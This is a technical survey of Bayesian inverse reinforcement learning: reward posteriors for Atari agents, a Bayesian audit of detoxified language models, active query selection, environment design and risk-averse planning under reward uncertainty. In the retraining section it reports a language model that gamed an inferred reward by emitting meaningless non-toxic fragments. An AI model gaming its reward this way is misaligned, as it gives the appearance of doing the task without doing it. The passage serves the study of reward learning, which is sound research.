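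The samples also give a distribution over any policy's return. Brown and colleagues played 100 games with a policy, averaged the summed features and multiplied the result by each sampled weight vector. They tried this on a policy that does nothing. In some games, this keeps the player alive until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps, so a learned reward that is slightly positive at every step can add up to a high return. The table compares this policy with the strongest of four partly trained agents, using the 5% value at risk (VaR).

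| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | VaR | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Seaquest | Trained agent | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

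The posterior worked as intended in Beam Rider, where a point estimate would have ranked the idle policy first but the VaR showed that it was risky. In Breakout, the VaR made the best policy look the riskiest, because no demonstration had scored more than 32 and the learner had no evidence about play above that score. In Seaquest, nearly all the posterior samples gave doing nothing a very high return.

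Further rankings corrected both failures, though a person has to suspect a policy before they can correct it this way. In Seaquest, adding one ranked stretch of idle play lowered the idle policy's mean to −321.7. In Breakout, adding one ranked game from each of the two suspect policies put them in the right order.

The posterior also overrated a policy trained on an inferred reward. In Beam Rider games cut to 2,000 steps, a policy trained with Bayesian REX had a predicted mean of 68.1 and a VaR of 38.1, compared with 36.7 and 19.5 for an agent trained on the true score. But the Bayesian REX policy's true score was only 649, while the other agent's was 2,135, so a learner choosing by either the mean or the more cautious VaR would have picked the worse policy.

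### A detoxified language model as the demonstrator

Bradley–Terry is also the standard likelihood for reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train language models on people's preferences. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, there is no planning problem to remove. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each word fragment as an action and adapts AVRIL to preferred and rejected responses. With the small model BART, this method correctly predicted 74.8% of helpfulness preferences, against 67.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The study didn't test whether the reward distribution had the right width.

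Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian inference to audit a model that has been through such training. They first trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the detoxified model with one from the original model and labelled the detoxified model's text as preferred. They aimed to recover the classifier's reward from these pairs.

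They defend the Bradley–Terry model as a way to tolerate inconsistent preferences, but there is a stronger argument for it. The training maximised reward minus a penalty, with weight κ, for drifting away from a frozen reference model. If that reference is the original model, the ideal result of such training gives text *o* a probability proportional to its original probability times e<sup>R(o)/κ</sup>. Now suppose an observer sees texts *a* and *b* without knowing which model wrote which. The original probabilities cancel, and the chance that *a* came from the detoxified model is

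$$\frac{e^{R(a)/\kappa}}{e^{R(a)/\kappa}+e^{R(b)/\kappa}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1/κ. The likelihood would therefore be exactly right if the model were ideally trained, β were correct, and the reward were linear in the features. Real training is not ideal, and Bou and colleagues also excluded unlikely words when generating the texts.

The features are averages of the language model's internal states, which stay fixed. The weights have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. Independent Gaussians can be much too narrow when the unknowns are correlated, as the two-action example in the previous section showed, and a language model's internal states are usually correlated.

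### Accuracy and calibration

Bou and colleagues repeated the exercise for helpfulness, using an existing helpfulness model as the true reward. The table shows results for Llama models with one and eight billion parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and the Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The last row, the log determinant of the posterior covariance, falls as the posterior narrows.

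| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Brier score, pairs | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Log determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The Brier scores for pairs are lower than the share of wrongly ranked pairs allows. When a pair is ranked wrongly, the true outcome has a predicted probability below one half, so the squared error is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs ranked wrongly, the score can't be lower than 0.062, and the scores in the other three columns are also below their minimums. Bou and colleagues readjusted the probabilities to fit observed outcomes before scoring them, which may explain the discrepancy. If the preferred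 text always came first, the adjustment could favour the first text regardless of its content. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes every pair in both orders for this reason.

Even correct figures would measure only predictions, as AVRIL's tests did, and not the width of the reward distribution.

### Misleading cues and retraining

Bou and colleagues tested whether the posterior could expose shortcuts by inserting irrelevant marker words into prompts. They tried to identify the affected outputs from the variance of the inferred reward. Ranking by variance placed a marked output above an unmarked one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 63% to 71% for the mean reward and less than 60% for the toxicity classifier.

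The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with the distance of a text's features from the training data. With a linear reward, the variance is φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the posterior covariance. If the weights have similar variances and the features are standardised, this is close to a squared distance by construction, so the high correlation is unsurprising. A detector of unusual text that used no information about rewards might have done as well. Bou and colleagues expect a reward model that has learned a shortcut to be overconfident, so high variance would not flag the cues it relies on.

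The last test was to retrain the original model on the inferred reward. Training with the true classifier as the reward had cut toxic continuations of high-risk prompts from between 12% and 26% to 2% or less for most models. Retraining the one-billion-parameter Llama model on the inferred reward gave a comparable reduction, but only when the posterior was based on at least two of the five batches of data. With the first batch alone, the model learned to game the reward by producing non-toxic but meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And".

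This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for the task, but weaker evidence that the method found the model's true objective, since many reward functions lead to similar behaviour. The retraining also used only the posterior mean, so it didn't test the posterior's uncertainty. Bou and colleagues report no retraining for helpfulness.

### A posterior narrows whether or not it is right

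Bou and colleagues use the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. The Bradley–Terry likelihood doesn't support their interpretation of the falling log determinant as evidence that ambiguity about the reward is disappearing, or their proposal to treat any widening of the posterior as a warning of conflicting data or a wrong model.

Swapping the preferred and rejected text in every pair would reverse the sign of every weight in the posterior but leave its width unchanged. Conflicting data can even make the posterior narrower. The example below uses a reward with one weight, a standard normal prior and β = 1, and the two options in every comparison differ by 1 in the feature. The standard deviations come from the curvature of the log posterior at its peak.

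| Comparisons won by the option with more of the feature | Most probable weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 1.99 | 0.29 |
| 180 of 200 (second batch agrees) | 2.09 | 0.22 |
| 100 of 200 (second batch says the opposite) | 0 | 0.14 |

The contradictory batch narrows the posterior most because, under the likelihood, an even split counts as precise evidence that the feature doesn't matter. The same thing happened to the learner in the section on mixtures that pooled the choices of two people with opposed aims. A later section explains more generally why a wrong model can produce a narrow posterior.

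The experiments also show that a posterior can become much narrower without becoming much more accurate. On toxicity, processing the data in five batches gave a log determinant of −897, against −196 for a single round, but ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly (75.2% against 76.0%). Results on single texts improved a little. With exact inference, splitting the data into batches doesn't change the final posterior, so if the single round used all the data, the extra narrowing came from the approximation. If it used only one batch, the other four made the posterior much narrower without improving its ordering of pairs.

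Comparing log determinants between models can also mislead, because the internal states have 2,048 dimensions in the smaller Llama model and 4,096 in the larger. If the features are the full states, the average log variance per weight on toxicity is −0.44 for the smaller model and −0.31 for the larger, so the larger model's posterior is wider per weight.

### Uncertainty below the last layer

Both Bayesian REX and the Alignment Auditor compute a posterior given one set of features. If φ is itself uncertain, the variance of a reward has two parts:

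$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid\phi)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\phi\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\phi]\big).$$

A posterior over the last layer estimates the first part for a single φ and omits the second. If the network gives two screens the same 64 features, every posterior sample assigns them the same reward, and adding more rankings cannot introduce any uncertainty about this.

The posteriors don't account for the possibility that another set of features would have been better, and this missing uncertainty can be large. Brown and colleagues repeated their experiments with features trained in different ways on the same demonstrations. Without the ranking task, the features led to scores of 180 or less in Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro. With the ranking task alone, the best scores were 4,276 and 479. The full set of tasks did better in both games, but in Space Invaders it lowered the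 best score from 1,482 to 1,119.

An ensemble, which trains several networks separately, lets the features vary too. Brown and colleagues tested an ensemble of five T-REX networks. It gave the idle policy a lower mean return than any of the partly trained agents in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But it also rated the weakest of those agents highest in Seaquest and Breakout, so it wasn't better overall.

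For language models, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) extends the posterior to adapters, small sets of trainable weights added inside the network. It uses a Gaussian approximation around one trained solution, so the posterior covers only features close to those already learned.

Modelling uncertainty in more of the network doesn't always give better results. In *RewardUQ*, a Bayesian last layer had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, ahead of methods that also adjust the features. But it beat those methods only when its features came from a model already trained to predict preferences, and did worse when they came from a general-purpose language model. Good features can matter more than a complete account of the uncertainty, though we can't tell from the posterior whether the features are good.

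Predictors can agree and still be wrong when they all miss the same information. In a robotics experiment, Khan and Šiljak (2026, *Nothing to Disagree About*) trained three predictors on the same frozen image features to forecast how a pushed block would move. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its normal level, while disagreement among the predictors fell by about a quarter. The features contained information about the change, but none of the predictors used it. A reward posterior lacks even that information when its features omit what matters. Brown and colleagues left detecting missing features to future work, and a later section describes attempts to do so in robot learning.

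## Choosing what to ask the demonstrator: active learning in gridworlds and beyond

With Bayesian REX, a person had to notice which behaviour needed another ranking. In active learning, the learner uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask. This saves the demonstrator's time and can cover risky situations that rarely come up in ordinary demonstrations.

In the standard setting, the learner repeats four steps:

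1. Compute the posterior from the demonstrations so far.
2. Score each possible starting state with an acquisition function, which estimates how useful a demonstration from that state would be.
3. Ask for a demonstration from the state with the highest score. The answer may be a single action or a whole trajectory.
4. Add the answer to the data and go back to step 1.

Ideally, the score would be the expected reduction in the apprentice's regret. But calculating that would require a new posterior and a new apprentice policy for every answer the demonstrator might give, so active learners use scores that take less computation.

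Three states show how these scores differ. Each has five actions, and β is 2.

- In the jail, the agent stays put whatever it does, so all five actions are equally good.
- At the signposted junction, the learner knows that left is best. Its Q-value is higher than that of right by either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability.
- At the unmarked junction, left is better than right by 1 with probability 80%, and right is better than left by 1 with probability 20%.

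At both junctions, the other three actions are so bad that the demonstrator almost never takes them, and the episode ends after one choice. Only a demonstration at the unmarked junction could improve the apprentice's policy.

### Policy entropy and regret at risk

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced active learning to the field. They noted that a learner can be very uncertain about the reward and still know what to do, because all the plausible rewards may favour the same action. Their score therefore measures uncertainty about the demonstrator's policy. Each reward sampled from the posterior gives a probability for each action. The method sorts these probabilities into equal bins between 0 and 1, computes the entropy across the bins for each action, and averages over the actions. The entropy for an action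 is 0 bits if all the samples fall into one bin and 1 bit if they split evenly between two.

This score doesn't measure whether the uncertainty affects the best choice. At the signposted junction, the demonstrator goes left with probability 0.73 or 0.88, depending on the reward. With ten bins, these values fall into different bins, and the samples split evenly between them. At the unmarked junction, the probability is 0.88 or 0.12, but the samples split 80–20, which gives lower entropy. The learner would therefore ask at the signposted junction, even though left is the best action there under both rewards.

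*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raises the same objection with a different example, in which the better action has a probability above 0.999 under both candidate rewards. That example works only with extremely narrow bins; with ten bins, both probabilities fall into the same one.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, scored states by the apprentice's regret instead. Their method, ActiveVaR, takes the policy that is optimal for the MAP reward and calculates its regret from each state under every posterior sample. The score is a high quantile of these regrets, usually the 95th percentile:

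$$\alpha(s)=\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}\left[V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi_A}_R(s)\right].$$

Here π<sub>A</sub> is the apprentice policy. ActiveVaR gives the signposted junction a score of 0 because the apprentice already goes left there. In 8 × 8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than choosing queries by policy entropy or at random. When people critiqued the apprentice's trajectories instead of giving actions, ActiveVaR learned less per query than a method based on information about the reward, but it chose each query in about a hundredth of a second, while the other method took over 14 minutes.

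Active learning has the largest advantage over random queries when few states are informative. If most states are informative, a random choice does nearly as well. Brown and colleagues made informative states rare in a grid with a barrier. There, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as active learning to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

ActiveVaR can ask about the wrong state because the regret from a state includes mistakes the apprentice would make later. The PAC paper's example has two rooms in a row. In room 1, one door gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to room 2, where one door gives 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which door is better in either room. With γ at 0.9, choosing wrongly in both rooms gives a regret of 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from room 1, while choosing wrongly in room 2 gives a regret of 20 from there. ActiveVaR therefore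 asks about room 1. If the demonstrator's answer settles which door is better, the expected regret, averaged over starts in both rooms, falls from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about room 2 would have reduced it to 1. A demonstration that continued through both rooms would have avoided the problem.

### Stuck in jail

In 2023, Sehee Kweon and colleagues proposed a score for whole trajectories. The learner averages the Boltzmann policies of its posterior samples to predict the demonstrator's actions. It then computes the entropy of the predicted action in each state and adds these entropies along the trajectory it expects:

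$$\alpha(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau}H\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) tested this score on a 6 × 6 grid with a jail in one corner. The learner was given the rewards for the goal (100) and for each step on a path (−1). It had to infer the rewards for mud, water and lava, starting with a uniform prior between −100 and 0 for each.

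In the jail, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each of the five actions with probability 0.2. The action entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions, and it stays at that value at every step because the agent can't leave. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration starting in the jail.

Any sequence of *T* actions in the jail has probability 0.2<sup>T</sup> under every reward function, so by Bayes' rule, a demonstration from there leaves the posterior unchanged. The scores then stay the same, and the learner keeps asking for demonstrations from the jail until its queries run out. In the experiments, it never asked for a demonstration from anywhere else.

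### Expected information gain

Action entropy combines uncertainty about the reward with the demonstrator's own randomness, which no amount of data can remove. Expected information gain (EIG) subtracts the second part. For a query that returns a single action, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s)=H\big(\mathbb{E}_R[\pi_R(\cdot\mid s)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_R\big[H(\pi_R(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

In the jail, both terms are 2.32 bits, so the EIG is zero. At the unmarked junction, the predicted action has an entropy of 0.84 bits. If the learner knew the reward, 0.53 bits would remain, so a demonstration there should provide about 0.32 bits of information about the reward.

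More generally, EIG is the amount by which the learner expects an answer to reduce the entropy of its posterior. For a trajectory τ from state *s*<sub>0</sub>, it equals

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid R,s_0}\left[\log p(\tau\mid R,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0,D)\right].$$

The learner can estimate this from posterior samples without computing any new posteriors:

1. Take a set of sampled reward functions and their Q-values.
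2. For each reward function, simulate trajectories by the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who has it.
3. Divide each trajectory's probability under its own reward function by its average probability under all the sampled ones.
4. Average the logarithms of these ratios.

The transition probabilities cancel in step 3. To save computation, Bajgar and colleagues run most of the simulations from starting states whose scores look high or are still uncertain. This was as accurate as dividing the simulations equally among the starting states, and it needed about half as many simulated trajectories.

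*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* calls this score Reward-EIG and recommends it when the goal is to learn the reward itself, for example to understand an animal's behaviour. It proposes PAC-EIG for learners that mainly need a good policy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a criterion that an apprentice policy meets if its regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

PAC-EIG is based on immediate regret, the value the apprentice loses by taking its own action in one state and acting optimally afterwards. It compares the apprentice's action with each alternative and sorts the loss into three classes: zero, less than ε(1 − γ), or at least ε(1 − γ). It then scores each possible query by the information the answer is expected to give about these classes. The threshold contains the factor 1 − γ because a loss repeated at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size.

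Information about the total regret would be a worse guide. Suppose the apprentice's action is worth 0 and there are two alternatives, one worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The regret is certainly 50, so a demonstration would give no information about it, but would show the learner which action to take.

The table gives the scores of the three example states for single-action queries.

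| Acquisition function | Jail | Signposted junction | Unmarked junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy, ten bins (bits) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| ActiveVaR (regret) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action entropy (bits) | 2.32 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Reward-EIG (bits) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| PAC-EIG (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

To estimate PAC-EIG, the learner groups posterior samples that have the same classes for all states and actions, then averages the demonstrator's action probabilities within each group. As described in the paper, this works poorly on larger grids. With 64 states and four actions in each, two samples must match on 256 classes to share a group, so a few hundred samples will rarely form groups. If every sample is alone in its group, the estimate equals the one for Reward-EIG. Comparing classes only in the states that the demonstration visits would avoid this problem, and the code may do so.

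### A guarantee of a trillion queries

The PAC paper proves a limit on the expected number of queries PAC-EIG needs. As long as no policy meets the PAC criterion, there is a state where the apprentice has a probability of at least δ/|*S*| of losing ε(1 − γ) or more, where |*S*| is the number of states. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves differently there depending on whether the apprentice's action is right, so a demonstration from that state provides at least a minimum amount of information. And because there are finitely many classes, the total amount to learn is finite. With |*A*| actions, the expected number of queries is at most

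$$\frac{4\ln 3\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}.$$

With 64 states, 4 actions, β = 2, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> queries. For the paper's experiment on a 10 × 10 grid, with 5 actions and β = 4, the formula would give about 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> queries, but a variant of PAC-EIG met the same criterion after about 50.

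The bound is so large partly because it allows for the hardest possible case. In the first example, the threshold for immediate regret is 0.01. If two actions differ by exactly that much, a demonstrator with a β of 2 chooses the better one 50.5% of the time. Identifying the better action with 90% reliability would then take about 16,000 choices, and the proof allows for every state to be this hard.

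The theorem is therefore useless for predicting how many demonstrations to collect, but it does rule out the failure in the jail. Until the apprentice is good enough, some query is always informative, and PAC-EIG will choose one. The proof depends on the three classes. A learner can always estimate continuous rewards more precisely, so one using Reward-EIG could in principle keep refining values that don't affect its policy.

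The guarantee also assumes exact calculations. In the 64-state example, the minimum gain is 3.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> nats per query (a nat is about 1.44 bits), far too little to detect with a few hundred posterior samples. The PAC criterion refers to the learner's posterior, so it means little if the prior or the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

In an earlier paper, *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) also derived a bound on the number of samples their active learning algorithm needs. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* describes its result as the first guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with noisy demonstrators.

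### The gridworld experiments of 2025

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared the acquisition functions in three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each. The simulated demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, and the learner was given their β.

In the grid with the jail, the learner reached an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs with either information-based score, but it learned nothing useful from queries chosen by action entropy.

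The 10 × 10 grids had a random reward in every state but only two possible starting states, so large parts of each grid hardly mattered for the apprentice's performance. Each query returned a single action. The best method for choosing queries was a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the apprentice's expected discounted number of visits to that state. By query 50, its apprentices had no regret under the true reward and met the PAC criterion with ε = δ = 0.1. Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and the original PAC-EIG performed about equally well, but worse than the weighted version.

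The theorem covers only the original version. That version's tie with ActiveVaR suggests that the improvement came from weighting by visits, not from using information gain. The experiment didn't test whether ActiveVaR would improve with similar weighting.

In the 8 × 8 grids, where the apprentice could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both information-based scores, and all three did better than policy entropy, action entropy and random queries. Action entropy stopped making much progress after about 50 queries because it kept going back to states with several similarly good actions. The information-based scores also did well when each query returned up to five steps.

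In their earlier paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared whole trajectories with single actions. The learner learned much more per query from trajectories. In 7 × 7 grids with random rewards, however, it learned less from a trajectory of 8.8 steps on average than from the same number of single actions, each from a state it had chosen. Some of a trajectory's steps are in states the learner already understands. Which is better depends on how much effort each requires from the demonstrator. Driving for a while in a simulator may be easier than judging dozens of unrelated traffic situations.

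Computing the scores took almost no time, but the MCMC samplers took between five seconds and five minutes to update the posterior after each query, even on these small grids.

### Active learning with QVIRL

QVIRL makes active learning feasible in larger environments because it is fast and provides a distribution over Q-values, which most acquisition functions need. Bajgar and colleagues first tested it in random 8 × 8 grids. The learner started with one trajectory and used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting states, from which the demonstrator gave five-step trajectories. QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, the slower sampler.

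AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after ten queries. It has no distribution over Q-values, so the experimenters sampled rewards from its posterior and solved the planning problem for each one. The comparison shows that a badly calibrated posterior hurts active learning, because the learner chooses its queries using wrong estimates of its own uncertainty.

In LunarLander, the learner again started with one trajectory. It then chose among 100 candidate starting states and received ten steps of demonstration per query. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR clearly outperformed random choices from the same candidates. No exact posterior was available for comparison. The candidates came from expert flights, so the learner could not request demonstrations from states that experts never reach, such as those an unskilled apprentice might reach.

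### Choosing the environment

Changing the starting state can't resolve all the uncertainty about the reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze with three goals, in which the demonstrator always goes to the nearest one. Repeated demonstrations in that maze never reveal the other two. If the learner can move the walls, it can make the demonstrator go to a different goal.

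The method chooses the environment in which the learner expects to do worst, even with its best policy. If *T* stands for the transition probabilities of an environment, the choice is

$$\max_T\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\left[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\right].$$

For each environment it considers, the learner needs to solve only one planning problem for the mean reward and one for each posterior sample, because of the mean-reward theorem.

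Suppose the learner knows that a nearby goal is worth 10 and another place is worth 4. A third place is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Ignoring discounting, the learner loses nothing by going to the nearby goal, so the original maze has an expected regret of zero. If a wall blocks that goal, the third place becomes the best choice, with an expected value of 5 rather than 4. The learner loses 4 if that place turns out to be worthless, so the expected regret is 2. The method would therefore block the known goal and watch where the demonstrator goes.

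Environments where the agent's actions make no difference have zero regret, so the method doesn't select them. It also ignores uncertainty about rewards that wouldn't affect behaviour in any available environment. If the expected regret reaches zero in every available environment, the policy for the mean reward is optimal in all of them, and they require no further demonstrations.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose environments without a prior or posterior. They estimate a single set of reward weights and surround it with a confidence set, a region that would contain the true weights in a stated share of repeated experiments. As in Cao and colleagues' analysis, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

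For each environment, the method computes a matrix *H* that measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the weights. If a change has no effect on behaviour, demonstrations in that environment can't detect it. Adding up the matrices of all past queries gives *H*<sub>past</sub>, which determines the shape of the confidence set. In the experiments, the learner chose the environment with the largest value of

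$$\log\det(H_{\text{past}}+H)-\log\det H_{\text{past}},$$

restricted to the changes that at least one environment can reveal. This is closely related to Reward-EIG. For a Gaussian posterior whose inverse covariance is proportional to *H*<sub>past</sub>, it would be exactly twice the expected information gain.

The method starts with a warm-up phase, trying the available environments in turn. Villin and colleagues prove that after this phase, its worst regret across these environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the length of the warm-up does. In a new environment, some regret may remain if behaviour there depends on aspects of the reward that none of the original environments could reveal.

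In a test with 100 random mazes, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance of a learner that tried the mazes in turn and used 100. But the guarantee doesn't apply to this version of the active learner, which had no warm-up. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. With no reachable goal, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that the accessible cells all had the same reward. The environment-design paper, by contrast, describes it as an advantage that its regret criterion generally selects mazes the demonstrator can solve.

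In another test, the learners received 100 demonstrations in ten random environments and then acted in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The first column shows results when the ten environments differed from one another about equally, and the second when some were nearly redundant and others very different.

| How the learner chose environments | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
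|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| In turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Always the same one | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments were evenly varied, nearly all of the improvement came from using more than one environment, and it hardly mattered which ones were chosen. Active selection helped more when some environments were redundant. The environment-design learner in this comparison used a point estimate of the reward, so the results don't show how the Bayesian version would have performed.

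### When to stop asking

An active learner also needs to know when to stop. ActiveVaR stops when its highest score falls below a threshold, so that the apprentice's regret is probably small from every starting state. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea into a general test. Because the scale of an inferred reward is arbitrary, they measure regret relative to that of a policy that acts at random:

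$$\frac{V^*_R-V^{\pi_A}_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{random}}_R}.$$

A value of 0.1 means the apprentice loses a tenth of what random behaviour would lose. The learner calculates this ratio for each posterior sample and stops when the 95th percentile is below a chosen threshold.

With a finite number of samples, the estimated percentile may be too low, so the test uses a slightly higher value. For 1,000 samples, it uses about the 961st smallest value instead of the 950th. If the samples were independent, that value would exceed the true percentile with 95% confidence. Successive MCMC samples are correlated, so the real confidence is lower.

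In simulated gridworld and driving tasks, the test was nearly always right about whether the apprentice was good enough. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that checked the apprentice against held-out demonstrations. A rule that stopped when the policy no longer changed needed fewer demonstrations in these tasks but was wrong much more often. Using ActiveVaR to choose the queries reduced the number of demonstrated states by a further 13%.

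Trinh and colleagues also calculated that two older, non-Bayesian bounds would require 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations in gridworlds for a relative regret of 0.1. Like the PAC-EIG theorem, these bounds cover the worst case, while the Bayesian test uses the posterior for the case at hand.

Eleven people then taught simulated agents in the same two tasks. The Bayesian test stopped after they had demonstrated 22% of the states in the gridworld and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the other two rules. The participants also gave its policies the highest average ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant.

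The learner can repeat the test after every demonstration without making it less reliable. With ordinary confidence intervals, repeated checking raises the chance of stopping on a lucky result. A correct posterior takes all the data into account, so if the learner stops only when it is 95% sure, it will be right at least 95% of the time on average over the prior. This also holds when the learner chooses its own queries, because the choices depend only on data it has already seen.

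But this argument holds only if the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right. Trinh and colleagues replaced some of the simulated demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The rate at which the learner wrongly declared that it had seen enough stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal, then rose above 5%.

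## Planning cautiously under reward uncertainty: inverse reward design and BROIL

A learner that can't ask any more questions must act on its current posterior. Suppose it has to choose between two routes. The safe route returns 5 under every plausible reward function. The shortcut may cross something the demonstrator wanted to avoid, so it returns 10 with posterior probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

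The shortcut has a higher mean than the safe route, 7 against 5, so a policy planned for the mean reward takes the shortcut. The 10% CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of the posterior, is −20 for the shortcut and 5 for the safe route. A planner can also maximise a weighted sum, with weight λ on the mean and 1 − λ on the CVaR. The shortcut then scores 7λ − 20(1 − λ), which exceeds the safe route's score of 5 when λ is above 25/27, or about 0.93.

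VaR would be a poor guide here. If the probability of the bad outcome were 9%, the shortcut's 10% VaR would be 10 even if the bad outcome were −2,000.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function instead of demonstrating the task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer expects her robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximizes it as written will drive straight through any lava in its path.

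The method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. If *w̃* is the list of feature weights she wrote and *w* is a candidate for the weights she intended, the likelihood is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)=\frac{e^{\beta w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\int e^{\beta w\cdot\tilde\phi(w')}\,dw'.$$

Here φ̃(*w̃*) is the average feature total of the trajectories that an agent with the written reward would follow in the training environment. The product *w* · φ̃(*w̃*) is therefore the average total reward of those trajectories under the true weights *w*. The formula describes a Boltzmann choice among all the reward functions the designer could have written.

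If the training environment has no lava, the lava feature is zero for every written reward. The weight on lava then affects neither the numerator nor *Z*(*w*), so with independent priors on the weights, its posterior is the same as its prior, whatever weight, if any, the designer wrote for lava. If two sensors always agree during training, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights, and the learner remains uncertain which sensor to trust when they disagree.

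The normaliser is hard to compute because each value inside the integral requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of reward functions, including the candidate itself. The other integrates over trajectories ξ instead of reward functions:

$$Z(w)\approx\left(\int e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}\,d\xi\right)^\beta.$$

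The second approximation turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The agent plans for the written reward in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers the reward from them. Without a normaliser, the method would repeat the error in the 2007 formula and favour weights that raise the reward of every trajectory.

### The worst sample and the choice of zero

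Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of weight vectors from this posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest return across the set is highest. They also tried taking the minimum separately at each step, which is more pessimistic because a different weight vector can apply at every step. This version proved more robust. They suggest this is because it needs only one sample that captures the worst case for each type of terrain, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that captures the worst case for all of them.

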